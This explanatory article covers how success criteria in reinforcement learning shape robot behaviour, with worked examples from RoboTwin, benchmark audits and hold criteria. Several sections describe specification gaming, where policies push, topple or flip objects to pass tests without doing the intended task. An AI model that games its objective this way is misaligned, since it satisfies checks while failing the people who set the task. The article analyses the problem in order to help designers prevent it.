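# How success criteria shape what a reinforcement learning policy learns

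## Episodes, rewards and success tests

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Engineers use the method for game-playing programs, robots and language models. It is attractive because they don't have to write down how to do the task, though they must still define what counts as having done it, in a form that a computer or a person can apply to thousands of attempts. This definition is the *success criterion*, and two criteria that look almost alike can produce quite different behaviour.

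The task of putting a can beside a pot illustrates most of this. It comes from RoboTwin 2.0, a collection of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. *RL with RoboTwin Benchmark*, a manual page for the robot-training framework RLinf, describes the task as using one arm to "pick up the can and move it to beside the pot". The manual for a later release has only "Move a can to beside the pot." Whether lifting is part of the task matters a good deal for a robot that learns from rewards, even though the two descriptions would pass as equivalent in conversation.

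### States, actions and returns

The *state* is the situation at one moment: where the can and the pot stand, the angle of each joint, whether the gripper is open. Strictly speaking, it holds everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The robot rarely has access to all of that. What it gets is an *observation*. In RLinf's set-up, this is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels from a head camera, optional wrist-camera images, 14 numbers for the pose of the arms, and the instruction in words. A can hidden behind the pot is part of the state and missing from the image. (Many papers call the observation the state and leave it at that.)

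An *action* is what the robot does next. Here it is another list of 14 numbers, which control the arm and gripper. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. It is usually a neural network, and it usually gives probabilities instead of one fixed answer, with π(a|s) being the probability of choosing action a in state s. Most recent robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on the can task in *SimpleVLA-RL*. Their policy outputs 25 actions at once, and the robot carries them out before the policy receives a new image.

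An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an ending. Li and colleagues report that moving the can takes 151 steps on average, and they cap RoboTwin episodes at 200, 400 or 800 steps, depending on the task. When an episode ends, the simulator sets up a new scene.

Every step can bring a reward. The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode, often with a discount on the later ones:

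$$G_t = \sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}$$

Here t is the current step, $R_{t+k}$ is the reward that arrives k steps later, T is the last step of the episode, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum. With a smaller γ, a reward is worth less the later it arrives. Suppose the robot earns a single reward of 1 when it places the can, and γ is 0.99. At the start of the episode, success at step 151 is worth 0.99 to the power of 150, or about 0.22, while success at step 200 is worth about 0.14. A slower robot therefore gets a lower return, even if the designer never specified a preference for speed. Since the same policy can do well in one episode and badly in the next, the goal of training is to maximize the *expected* return, the average over many episodes.

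### How rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent

This kind of learning depends on variation between attempts. Li and colleagues start with a policy that has already learned to imitate recorded demonstrations, and they run it eight times from the same starting scene. The policy picks its actions partly at random, so the attempts differ, and the simulator gives each a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm then makes every action in the high-scoring attempts a little more likely and every action in the low-scoring ones a little less likely, within a limit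 on how much one update can change the policy. The next batch contains more attempts that resemble the successes, and the cycle repeats.

All the actions in a successful attempt get the same credit, so a pointless detour gets as much as the decisive grasp. The algorithm has no information about the task beyond the 1 or the 0, so it reinforces any behaviour that produces a 1. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Li and colleagues therefore discard such groups, along with groups where all eight succeed, and sample again. When they left out the demonstrations, the policy's success rate on the can task was zero both before and after training. With 100 demonstrations the rate rose from 9.4 to 51.6 per cent, and with 1,000 from 28.1 to 61.2 per cent. Using the same algorithm, RLinf reports a rise from 9.37 to 83.59 per cent. These figures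 measure how often the simulator's test gave a 1, which is narrower than how often the robot did what somebody wanted.

### Intended task, success criterion and reward

A designer has to distinguish between the intended task, the success criterion, the success test and the reward, which are easy to confuse. The *intended task* is what the designer wants done, including the requirements nobody wrote down. For the can, these might be that it ends upright with its contents still inside and that the pot stays where it was. The *success criterion* is the stated condition under which an episode counts as a success. A *success test*, which may be a piece of code, a trained model or a person, applies that condition to each episode. The *reward* is the number that training optimizes, and it may or may not come from the success test.

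The can task shows how much the three can differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an episode succeeds if it ends with the centre of the can within 5 centimetres of a marked spot beside the pot. The reward at each step is minus the distance in metres from the can to that spot, which the designer hopes will speed up learning. The can starts 40 centimetres away and moves at a steady pace, and every episode lasts 200 steps without discounting.

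| What the arm does | Intended task done? | Passes the test? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the can upright to the spot in 150 steps | Yes | Yes | about −30 |
| Knocks the can over, so that it rolls to the spot in 50 steps and stays there | No | Yes | about −10 |
| Carries the can upright in 50 steps and sets it down 6 centimetres from the spot | Yes, for most people | No | about −20.5 |

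The episode in which the can is knocked over earns the highest return, but it is a *false success*, an episode that passes the success test without completing the intended task. The episode that leaves the can standing 6 centimetres from the spot fails the test, yet it earns more than the only episode that is correct in every respect. A policy trained on this reward would drift towards knocking cans over, and its reported success rate would be high.

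Real experiments can also keep the three separate. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) wanted a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target quickly and stay there. They trained policies for this intention in three ways. The first rewarded the arm for being close to the target, with a bonus inside it. The second gave 1 for every step inside the target and 0 elsewhere. The third, a *minimum-time reward*, gave −1 per step until the arm reached the target and almost stopped, which ended the episode. Because the returns were on different scales, comparing them directly would have meant little, so Vasan and colleagues measured how many steps each policy took to reach the target and how many it then spent there. On the easier version of the task, the minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast as the others,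 even though they had learned more slowly.

*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective but not the intended task. In a standard example, described in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a robot was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the robot learned to turn the block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues add that surprising solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell a clever one from a degenerate one. I think that is right if we look only at the behaviour, because whether a solution counts as gaming depends on what was intended. For example, Li and colleagues' robot learned to push the can into place instead of lifting it, which is gaming only if somebody wanted it lifted.

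### Sparse and shaped rewards, terminations and truncations

A *sparse reward* depends only on whether the episode meets the success criterion. A *shaped reward* also pays for partial progress, such as moving the can closer to the pot, which gives the agent something to learn from before its first success but can also lead it astray, as it did a boat-racing agent that circled for bonus points instead of finishing the race. Li and colleagues write the two as ends of one scale:

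$$r_t = \alpha \, I_{\text{success}} + (1-\alpha)\sum_i w_i \, \phi_i(s_t, a_t)$$

The term $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Each φ measures some kind of progress, such as distance to the goal, and each w sets how much that progress counts toward the reward. Training used α = 1, which rewards only success, because progress measures have to be designed by hand for each new task, while the binary success reward can be reused.

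An episode can end by termination or truncation. *Termination* occurs when the task itself ends, through success or irreparable failure, and the agent can earn no further reward. *Truncation* occurs when something outside the task, such as a time limit, ends an episode that could have continued. If the can is halfway to the pot when the episode reaches its limit at step 200, the can's position is no worse than it was a moment earlier. Gym, a widely used software interface between learning programs and their tasks, used to report both kinds of ending as a single "done" signal. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains the change to separate signals in version 0.26.

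### The five parts of a success criterion

Setting a success criterion means deciding which states count as success, when to check for them, what ends the episode, how the result becomes a reward, and who judges. Designers often make some of these decisions without noticing, by accepting the simulator's defaults.

The *target set* contains every state that the criterion accepts. RoboEval defines this set fairly carefully for *lift pot*, a simulated task for two arms. The pot must be at least 0.10 metres above its starting height, within 20 degrees of vertical, and clear of both cabinets. The target set for the can needs the same care. Someone has to decide how near the can must be to count as "beside" the pot, whether either side of the pot will do, and whether the can may lie on its side.

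The same movement can pass or fail depending on when success is checked. A can that slides across the right spot and off the table passes if one moment in the target set is enough, but fails if only the final state matters. To guard against lucky moments, a pan-placing task in DexSuite, another set of simulated tasks, requires the gripper to be clear of the pan for several frames. RLinf recommends monitoring a training signal called "success_once", which, judging by its name, counts an episode as a success if it passes at any point.

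Programmers often end an episode when the success test passes, but they can choose a different rule for ending it. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), an episode stops and resets as soon as the robot succeeds or time runs out. If the can task works this way and the test does not require an open gripper, the episode can stop while the robot is still holding the can, and training then includes no experience of letting go.

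A pass or fail result can become a reward in many ways, such as a 1 at the end of the episode, a penalty for each step before success, or one term in a longer sum. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), a method for training robot policies with varied instructions, uses the simplest form, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Any attempt that opens the drawer earns 1, whether the instruction was to open the drawer or to pull the handle, because the reward depends on the task and not the wording. Varying the instructions only helps to produce attempts that earn the reward.

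In a simulator, a few lines of code can judge success because the can's exact coordinates are available. On a real table, unless somebody installs a way to measure those coordinates, a person or a model that looks at images has to decide. In *RL Token* (2026), which refines robot policies for high-precision tasks, a human supervisor labels the end of each episode as success or failure, and that label is the whole reward. Such a judge can reject a toppled can that a distance check would accept. But a judge with only one camera view may mistake a can standing well in front of the pot for one standing beside it, and the policy will still receive a reward of 1.

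## Which final states count as success

A success test that checks only where the can ends up gives the same reward whether the robot carried, pushed or rolled it there. Designers often choose such a test on purpose, because they don't have to list every acceptable way to move a can, and the policy may find a better one than they had in mind. But the robot will still settle on a particular way, and the test gives the designer no control over which one.

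Call each general way of doing the task a *route*. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy takes route i, and $q_i$ the probability that an attempt by that route ends in the target set. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, without discounting, the expected return is

$$J = \sum_i p_i \, q_i$$

Under this criterion, one route is better than another only if it has a higher q, the probability of passing the test. A route that scratches the table or takes twice as long is as good as any other with the same q, and training shifts probability towards whichever route passes most often.

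Leaving the policy free to choose how it reaches the goal can help. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robot arms and hands to move objects to target positions. Their best algorithm generally learned more from a pass-or-fail reward than from one based on distance. One reason they suggest is that a distance reward "biases the policy towards a specific strategy". It rewards moving the object straight towards the goal, although getting a proper grip first might be better.

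### Pushing instead of grasping

The robot that learned to push the can is the clearest example of a policy changing how it completes a task. For each RoboTwin task, Li and colleagues trained their policy to imitate 1,000 demonstrations, then ran reinforcement learning on 1,000 starting scenes with varied clutter, lighting, table height and wording. In every demonstration of the can task, the arm grasped the can, moved it and put it down. After reinforcement learning, the arm pushed the can to the pot without grasping it. It also pushed objects instead of grasping them in two tasks that involve placing one object to the left or right of another. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut", for push-driven shortcut.

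The success rates below, after 100 and after 1,000 demonstrations per task, come from 100 scenes that the policy had not met in training.

| Task | Demonstrations | Success before reinforcement learning (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the can beside the pot | 100 | 9.4 | 51.6 |
| | 1,000 | 28.1 | 61.2 |
| Place an object to the left of another | 100 | 7.8 | 25.0 |
| | 1,000 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
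| Place an object to the right of another | 100 | 7.8 | 27.2 |
| | 1,000 | 28.7 | 37.5 |

Li and colleagues show pushing in sequences of images but don't report what share of the successes were pushes. Some of the improvement may have come from better grasping, so we can't tell from these rates how much pushing contributed.

The demonstrations contained no pushes, so the first pushes must have come from randomness in the policy's actions. Failed grasps are a plausible source, because a gripper that arrives slightly off target can knock the can along the table, occasionally to the right place. Several training settings made it easier for such accidents to spread. Li and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.6, which made the policy's choices more random than usual, and let each update increase an action's probability by about 28 per cent instead of 20. They also dropped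 a common penalty for straying from the starting policy, partly because it might hold back new behaviour. On a separate set of long tasks, the first two changes raised success by about 15 and 10 percentage points respectively, while dropping the penalty made little difference. Li and colleagues did not test whether pushing would have appeared without these changes.

### Why training came to prefer pushing

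Li and colleagues attribute pushcut to the equal rewards for grasping and pushing, which leave the policy free to explore. This explains why pushing was allowed, but not why the policy came to prefer it, since equal rewards give no reason to switch from one to the other. In the first version of their paper, they add that pushing is more efficient and that training gradually eliminates less efficient behaviour. But their reward contains no term for efficiency, and a success at step 80 earns the same reward of 1 as a success at step 180. The preference must have come from something else, probably the greater reliability of pushing.

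Suppose, with invented numbers, that pushing succeeds in 80 per cent of tries and grasping in 60 per cent. The policy has a single adjustable parameter θ, which sets the probability p of pushing through the usual S-shaped function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Its expected return is 0.8p + 0.6(1 − p). Because p changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p), the gradient, which is the direction and strength of the training signal, is

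$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(0.8-0.6)$$

The difference in reliability determines whether pushing becomes more or less common, and the factor p(1 − p) affects how quickly. This factor is tiny when pushing is rare. The gradient is about 0.002 at p = 0.01 and 0.05 at p = 0.5, which is 25 times as large. If each update adds the gradient to θ, pushing needs about 475 updates to grow from 1 to 10 per cent of attempts, but only about 130 more to reach 90 per cent. From a start of 0.1 per cent, it needs about 5,000 updates to reach 10 per cent. A shortcut that is better than the demonstrated method may therefore not show up in a training run of ordinary length.

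Unlike the example, the algorithm that Li and colleagues used divides by the group's standard deviation, which would roughly double the gradient here. It also samples attempts in groups of eight, so when one attempt in a hundred is a push, only about one group in 13 contains a push. The change looks more abrupt in tests than it is, because Li and colleagues had the policy always take the most probable action when testing. In the example, the robot would grasp in every test until p passed one half, and push in every test afterwards.

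The example also holds the two success rates fixed, but in practice a policy gets better at whatever it does often. Grasping might have reached 95 per cent with enough practice, but a policy that has almost stopped grasping no longer gets that practice. An early lead for pushing can therefore become permanent, even if grasping would have been better in the long run.

Speed can still matter indirectly, through the step limit. Li and colleagues don't list the limit for the can task. If it was 200 steps, the lowest they used, the policy could issue eight batches of 25 actions. A typical demonstration lasts 151 steps and so uses seven batches, which leaves one for a second try after a missed grasp. A quicker route would leave more time to recover, which would raise the success rate.

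A less visible preference for speed comes from the training formula. It divides the credit for each attempt by the attempt's length, and attempts end as soon as they succeed. Each action in a short success therefore gets more credit than each action in a long one, including the early actions that commit the arm to pushing or grasping. Suppose both routes succeed 70 per cent of the time, a successful push takes 100 steps, a successful grasp takes 150, and failures run to 200. A success scores 0.3 above the average and a failure 0.7 below it. Before dividing by length, the average score is zero on both routes, so neither has an advantage. After dividing, the average credit per action is

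$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100} - \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200} = 0.00105 \text{ for pushing}$$

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{150} - \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200} = 0.00035 \text{ for grasping}$$

The policy drifts towards pushing even though the two routes are equally reliable. With these numbers, the effect is as strong as if both routes took 150 steps and pushing were about 13 percentage points more reliable. A designer who chose a binary reward to stay neutral about speed would probably not expect this.

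Reliability seems the most likely main cause of the switch in the can task, where success more than doubled. A preference for short attempts alone would not produce that increase. In the two object-placing tasks, where success rose by less than nine points after 1,000 demonstrations, the division by length could have mattered more. Chance can also switch a policy from one route to another, but it is a poor explanation for the same change in three tasks. Counting successes by route would settle much of this, as would retraining with a longer step limit or without the division by length. Li and colleagues report none of these checks.

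### A discovery or a missing requirement

Li and colleagues present pushcut as a discovery. They compare it to the "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned new ways of reasoning during reinforcement learning, and use it to argue that reinforcement learning can go beyond copying demonstrations. If the goal is only to get an empty can beside a pot, they are right, because pushing the can achieves that and requiring a grasp would only make the robot worse at the task.

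The other view is that the success criterion left something out. A full, open can may spill when pushed, and a fragile object may tip over and break. If the next job is to put the can into a basket, the robot has to be holding it, so a policy that has stopped grasping is a bad starting point. Pushing also needs a clear, flat surface between the can and the pot. Li and colleagues tested policies for four tasks on real robots, but these did not include the can task or the object-placing tasks, so it is unknown whether the pushes would work on a real table.

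RoboTwin's wording partly supports the second view. Baidu's *Robotwin 2.0 快速实践*, a quick-start guide for the simulator, reproduces a longer description of the can task that includes the line "Grasp the can, and move the can upward." The descriptions of the two object-placing tasks also mention grasping. But these texts contain programming hints, such as which function to call or how far to shift a coordinate, so they look more like directions for scripting a demonstration than a statement of what the user needs. They show that somebody expected a grasp, but it is less clear whether anybody required one.

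A designer who wants the robot to grasp can often get this by changing the set of targets, without adding a rule about method. In the pick-and-place task that Plappert and colleagues built, the target for the box is sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air. Pushing can't lift the box, so a policy that only pushes will fail a good share of its episodes. To prevent grasping in their pushing task, they locked the robot's fingers. The policy still usually learned to mix pushing with rolling, because the success criterion allows both even though the task is named for pushing.

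### What success tests accept by mistake

People can reasonably disagree about whether the test for the can was wrong, but other tests contain plain errors. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the success tests of three simulated benchmarks, which are standard collections of tasks for comparing robot policies. Developers usually check such a test by running a scripted demonstration and confirming that it passes. This shows that the test accepts one correct way of doing the task, but a learned policy reaches many states that no demonstration visits.

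The audit looked for errors in those states. For each task, a language model wrote down what the instruction requires and, separately, what the test's code accepts. It then proposed up to four situations where the two should disagree and wrote a short program to create each one in the simulator, using realistic robot movements where possible. The original test ran on each result. A second model, which had not seen the code, looked at images from several cameras and judged whether the robot had carried out the instruction. Song and colleagues counted an error only if the images clearly contradicted the test's verdict and the robot could really have reached the situation, which ruled out cases such as an object hanging in mid-air.

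Across 142 tasks, the first model proposed 568 situations, and the test gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them. The image review eliminated about two thirds of these, for RoboTwin mostly because the situation was physically unrealistic. That left 61 distinct errors in 49 tasks. Song and colleagues call the false successes "phantom successes" and the valid executions that a test rejects "silent failures".

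| Benchmark | False successes | Valid executions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 21 |

RoboTwin's test for shaking a bottle passes once the robot has lifted the bottle 3 centimetres off the table, even if the robot never shakes it. Its test for putting an object on a stand checks that the object is within 3 centimetres of the stand horizontally and that the gripper has received a command to open, but it does not check height. It passed with a computer mouse still in the gripper, 21 centimetres above the stand. RoboCasa365 counts a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside the cup. By contrast, RoboDojo is too strict when it rejects a digit 8 that the robot has turned by 180 degrees, since the digit looks the same either way up.

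Two human annotators agreed with all 61 findings and found no genuine errors in a sample of 50 situations that the review had rejected, so the errors in the audit seem to be real. The number it missed is unknown because errors that the first model did not generate never reached the simulator. The count of 61 is therefore best read as a minimum.

Whether some of the rejected executions should count as successes depends on which text defines the task. Song and colleagues fault a RoboTwin test for requiring two bottles to end up at the centre of the table, because the instruction only asks the robot to pick them up. They also fault a test for requiring a stapler to be aligned when it is placed on a mat, which the instruction doesn't mention. However, the tests agree with the developers' longer descriptions, reproduced by Baidu, which require the bottles to move to target locations and the stapler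 to be aligned. The two manual descriptions of the can task differ in the same way, so an auditor's verdict on a pushed can would depend on which description the auditor used.

Song and colleagues then repaired the tests and scored existing policies with both versions. On RoboTwin, success rates fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points for all five policies. On RoboDojo they rose, by up to 9.1 points. That figure comes from ten of 110 episodes, all in tasks where the audit had already found an error, so it overstates the effect on the whole benchmark. The ranking of the policies did not change on any benchmark, but success rates on individual tasks changed much more. In a task where the robot must press a bell, the original test accepted a gripper that stopped up to 2 centimetres short of it. After the repair, one policy's success rate on this task fell from 95 to 20 per cent, another lost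 all its successes, and a third lost none.

### Training against a faulty test

Song and colleagues trained no policies, so their results show how often faulty tests mislead people who compare robots, but not what a robot learns from such tests. Li and colleagues used the results of RoboTwin's tests as their only reward. The audit later found errors in several of their tasks, including picking up two bottles and dropping bottles into a bin. In the bin task, success rose from 42.2 to 60.9 per cent. The test that Song and colleagues examined does not require the robot to let go of the bottle, so if Li and colleagues used the same version, some of those successes may have ended with a bottle still in the gripper. This would not always be serious, because when the auditors let ten such episodes continue and opened the gripper, the object ended up in the correct place every time.

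The bell task is a rare test of how such training carries over to reality. Li and colleagues trained a policy in simulation and then ran it on a real robot, where success required actually pressing the bell. Real success rose from 30 to 60 per cent over 50 trials, so the training made real presses more common even if the simulator gave credit for near misses. They don't report how the remaining 40 per cent failed, and in some of those trials the robot may have stopped just above the bell.

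The two kinds of error should affect training differently. A false success is an easy route into the target set, so the argument about reliability applies to it. Lifting a bottle is easier than lifting and shaking it, so lifting alone will succeed more often. RoboTwin also ends the episode at the first passing state, so the robot never reaches the shaking step and the policy gets no practice at it.

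A test that rejects valid executions adds a hidden requirement. A policy that sometimes meets this requirement by accident may learn to satisfy it by trial and error, but this takes extra effort on something nobody asked for. If the policy never meets the requirement, it learns nothing. A policy called Evo-1 scored zero on the stapler task under the original test because it left the stapler a few degrees off the required angle. Under the repaired test, it succeeded in most episodes. Reinforcement learning starting from Evo-1 under the original test would have treated every attempt as an equal failure, including the valid ones.

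### How close is close enough

The stapler's angle is an example of a *tolerance*, the largest error that the test accepts. Almost every criterion about a final position needs one, because no robot puts an object on an exact point. Plappert and colleagues accept an error of 5 centimetres when a robot arm moves an object. When a robot hand turns a block, they accept a rotation error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) and, in the versions with a target position, a position error of 1 centimetre.

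A looser tolerance makes success more common early in training, which gives the algorithm more to learn from. Suppose a policy always pushes the can, and the can's final position varies around the target with a standard deviation of 2.8 centimetres in each direction along the table. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the policy succeeds in 80 per cent of attempts, and about 83 per cent of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. With a tolerance of 1 centimetre, it succeeds in 6 per cent of attempts. All eight attempts fail in about 60 per cent of groups, and Li and colleagues' algorithm would discard those groups.

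A loose tolerance tends to produce a less precise policy. A can 4.9 centimetres from the target earns the same reward as one placed exactly on it, so once nearly all attempts land inside the limit, further accuracy adds almost no reward. In this example, 99.6 per cent of attempts pass a 5-centimetre test once the standard deviation has fallen to 1.5 centimetres. To reach the same pass rate with a 1-centimetre tolerance, the policy would have to reduce the standard deviation to 3 millimetres.

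An angular tolerance is harder to meet when an object can turn in more directions. If the object can turn only about a vertical axis, a random orientation falls within 0.1 radians of the target about 3 per cent of the time. If it can turn in any direction, as a block in a robot hand can, the chance is about 1 in 19,000. In the hand tasks, the standard algorithm that Plappert and colleagues tried often learned nothing. It did much better with Hindsight Experience Replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching whatever state it did reach. This lets the policy learn from attempts that miss a tight tolerance, without loosening the tolerance.

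A designer should also leave angles that make no difference out of the success criterion. Plappert and colleagues ignore rotation about a pen's long axis, but RoboDojo's test for the digit 8 requires the robot to get a half turn right, even though an 8 looks the same either way up.

Tolerance can even determine which route succeeds more often. Suppose the pushing policy is the same as above, while grasping fails to grip the can 40 per cent of the time but, when it does grip, places the can with a standard deviation of only 5 millimetres. At a tolerance of 5 centimetres, pushing succeeds 80 per cent of the time and grasping 60 per cent, as before.

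| Tolerance | Pushing succeeds | Grasping succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 80% | 60% |
| 4 cm | 64% | 60% |
| 3 cm | 44% | 60% |
| 2 cm | 23% | 60% |
| 1 cm | 6% | 52% |

When the tolerance is below about 3.8 centimetres, grasping is more reliable than pushing, so training would favour it even though the criterion doesn't mention grasping. A designer who picked 5 centimetres to help the policy learn would have chosen pushing without knowing it. Tightening the tolerance later may not undo the choice, because by then the policy may grasp so rarely that the signal for grasping is as weak as the signal for pushing was at the start.

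## When the test is applied: reaching, holding and following an order

The target set describes the state at a single step, but an episode has hundreds of steps, so the designer also has to decide when the can must be in the target set. Let $g_t$ be 1 if the state at step t is in the target set and 0 otherwise, and let T be the last step of the episode. Four criteria are common.

| Criterion | An episode passes if | In symbols |
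|---|---|---|
| Once | the state is in the target set at any step | $g_t = 1$ for some t |
| At the end | the state is in the target set at the last step | $g_T = 1$ |
| Hold | the state stays in the target set for k steps in a row | $g_t = g_{t+1} = \dots = g_{t+k-1} = 1$ for some t |
| In order | the episode meets conditions $c_1, c_2, \dots$ one after another | $c_1$ at $t_1$, $c_2$ at $t_2$, …, with $t_1 < t_2 < \dots$ |

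### One target, four verdicts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an episode lasts ten steps and the can must come within 5 centimetres of its target. The hold criterion is met when the can stays within that distance for three steps in a row. The in-order criterion is met when the robot grasps the can, lifts it, places it within that distance and lets go, in that order. The table gives the can's horizontal distance from the target at each step, and the step at which each criterion is met.

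| What happens | Distance at steps 1 to 10 (cm) | Once | At the end | Hold | In order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hard push sends the can through the target | 30, 16, 3, 9, 18, 24, 27, 28, 28, 28 | step 3 | fails | fails | fails |
| A slow push is still under way when time runs out | 30, 27, 24, 21, 18, 15, 12, 9, 6, 3 | step 10 | step 10 | fails | fails |
| A gentle push parks the can, and the arm knocks it away while withdrawing | 30, 20, 10, 4, 2, 2, 2, 3, 9, 14 | step 4 | fails | step 6 | fails |
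| The arm grasps the can (step 2), lifts it (3), places it (7) and lets go (8), but the can is tilted and rolls off | 30, 30, 30, 22, 14, 8, 4, 4, 7, 9 | step 7 | fails | fails | step 8 |

All four episodes pass the once criterion. If later rewards count for less, the hard push earns the most because it meets the criterion first. Only the slow push passes the end criterion, only the gentle push passes the hold criterion, and only the carried can passes the order criterion. None of the four movements leaves the can standing beside the pot with the gripper out of the way. To reject them all, the designer would have to combine criteria, for example by requiring the stages in order, followed by a three-step hold after the release.

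The at-end criterion doesn't reward arriving early, even with discounting, because the reward always comes at the last step. Staying at the target helps only because it makes success at that step more likely. A policy that can observe the time could learn to arrive on the final step, still moving, while one that can't has to reach the target and stay there, since any step might be the last.

### What a single touch teaches

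The once criterion can teach a robot to reach its goal in a way that makes staying there impossible. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots under both the once and the hold criterion. In the once version, training minimized the time until the robot first touched the goal region, and nothing after that moment counted. In the hold version, the robot had to stay in the region for k steps in a row. The experimenters tested each policy in episodes of 1,000 steps and measured how often it touched the region and how many steps it spent there.

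Under the once criterion, a humanoid robot controlled by a 4-layer network touched the goal in fewer than 40 per cent of episodes, while one controlled by a 32-layer network touched it in every episode. But the humanoid spent negligible time at the goal with every network size, because it lunged at the target at full speed and fell over on arrival. Larger networks also raised a robot arm's success rate at pushing a cube to a target from roughly 40 to 90 per cent, but the arm improved by hitting the cube so hard that it shot past the target.

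Requiring a hold changed the behaviour. With k = 32, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and spent nearly 600 of the 1,000 steps at the goal. With k = 20, the cube spent about 800 steps there. A four-legged robot in a maze spent more than 800 steps at the goal even under the once criterion. It overshot, turned round and came back, because its policy headed for the goal from wherever it was. A single touch is therefore a reasonable criterion when the robot can easily undo an overshoot, which a humanoid that has fallen over can't do.

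These robots were also under time pressure, which explains why they moved at full speed. The classic control theory solution for minimizing the time to first contact typically drives the controls to their limits, with no braking at the end. Vasan and colleagues avoided this by counting the target as reached only once their arm had almost stopped.

### How long a hold has to last

The right value of k depends on how hard it is to stay in place. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues derive a lower bound on the expected number of steps at the goal:

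$$\text{steps at goal} \geq (1-p_k)\,\big(H - \mathbb{E}[\min(T_k, H)]\big)$$

H is the episode length, and $T_k$ is the number of steps before the first k-step hold begins. The term $p_k$ is the highest probability, across all later steps, that the robot is outside the goal region. If the hold begins after 200 of 1,000 steps and $p_k$ is 0.43, the robot spends at least 0.57 × 800, or 456, steps at the goal. If $p_k$ is 1, the bound is zero.

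For both the arm and the humanoid, $p_k$ was close to 1 at k = 1. For the arm, a four-step hold lowered it to about 0.30, because a cube that has come to rest stays where it is. The humanoid has to keep its balance the whole time, and its $p_k$ stayed near 1 up to k = 8, so using the arm's four-step hold for the humanoid would have gained almost nothing. The humanoid's $p_k$ fell to about 0.75 at k = 16 and 0.43 at k = 32.

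A hold requirement can also be too strict. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) describes a simulated task in which one gripper hands a cube to another. To pass the strict test, the receiving gripper must hold the cube alone for 25 steps in a row (half a second) within about two seconds of the first success. One policy had 183 successes that failed this test, but in 120 of them the receiving gripper still held the cube ten seconds later, so the handover was slow but complete. Training on the strict test would have counted these handovers as failures and pushed the policy towards making the giving gripper let go sooner.

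Another option is to wait until everything is still before applying the test. In one real-robot task in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026), the robot pulls a mug into a marked square, and the mug must remain inside after all motion has stopped. This needs no fixed k, but it does require a definition of "still".

### How benchmarks count success

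Most robot benchmarks use the once criterion. In Meta-World, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, an episode succeeds if the success flag is 1 at any point, "not just at the end of the episode", according to the benchmark's *Evaluation* page. The sample code stops the episode at that point. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) explains that episodes in LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks, end as soon as the simulator reports success, so LIBERO in effect uses the once criterion too. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots with rewards from a video-language model, counts even a brief lift as a success and describes this as consistent with earlier work.

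ManiSkill, a robot simulator, lets test episodes continue after a success. It records whether the policy met the success criterion at any step (success_once) and whether it met it at the last step (success_at_end). The *Setup* guide for learning from demonstrations calls success_once generally "the only metric that matters" and the one that researchers typically report. The *Setup* guide for reinforcement learning lists both figures without ranking them.

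If an episode stops at the first success, nobody can tell whether the success would have lasted. *PermVLA* (2026) discusses a task in which the robot turns on a stove and puts a pot on it. One policy passed with the pot lying on its side, and another passed while the gripper was still touching the pot. The results don't show what happened next in either case.

Published results that give both figures are less common, but they show that the choice can reverse a ranking. *Keypose or Dense?* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a robot to learn cube stacking from 100 demonstrations. A *dense* policy predicts a target for every step of the movement. A *keypose* policy predicts only where the arm should be at the end of the current stage of the task, and a simple controller moves it there.

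| Policy | Success at any step (%) | Success at the last step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 79.7 | 71.2 |
| Keypose | 83.6 | 61.1 |
| Dense, with a learned stop | 79.5 | 77.4 |
| Keypose, with a learned stop | 84.6 | 77.2 |

Without a learned stop, the keypose policy was ahead by 4 points under the once criterion and behind by 10 at the end. It lost 27.6 per cent of its successes after reaching them, against 10.3 per cent for the dense policy. The learned stop is an extra output that predicts when the task is over, after which the robot holds still. With it, the two were level at the end. (In the first two rows, the any-step figures average 12 training runs and the last-step figures 6, so they don't come from exactly the same policies.)

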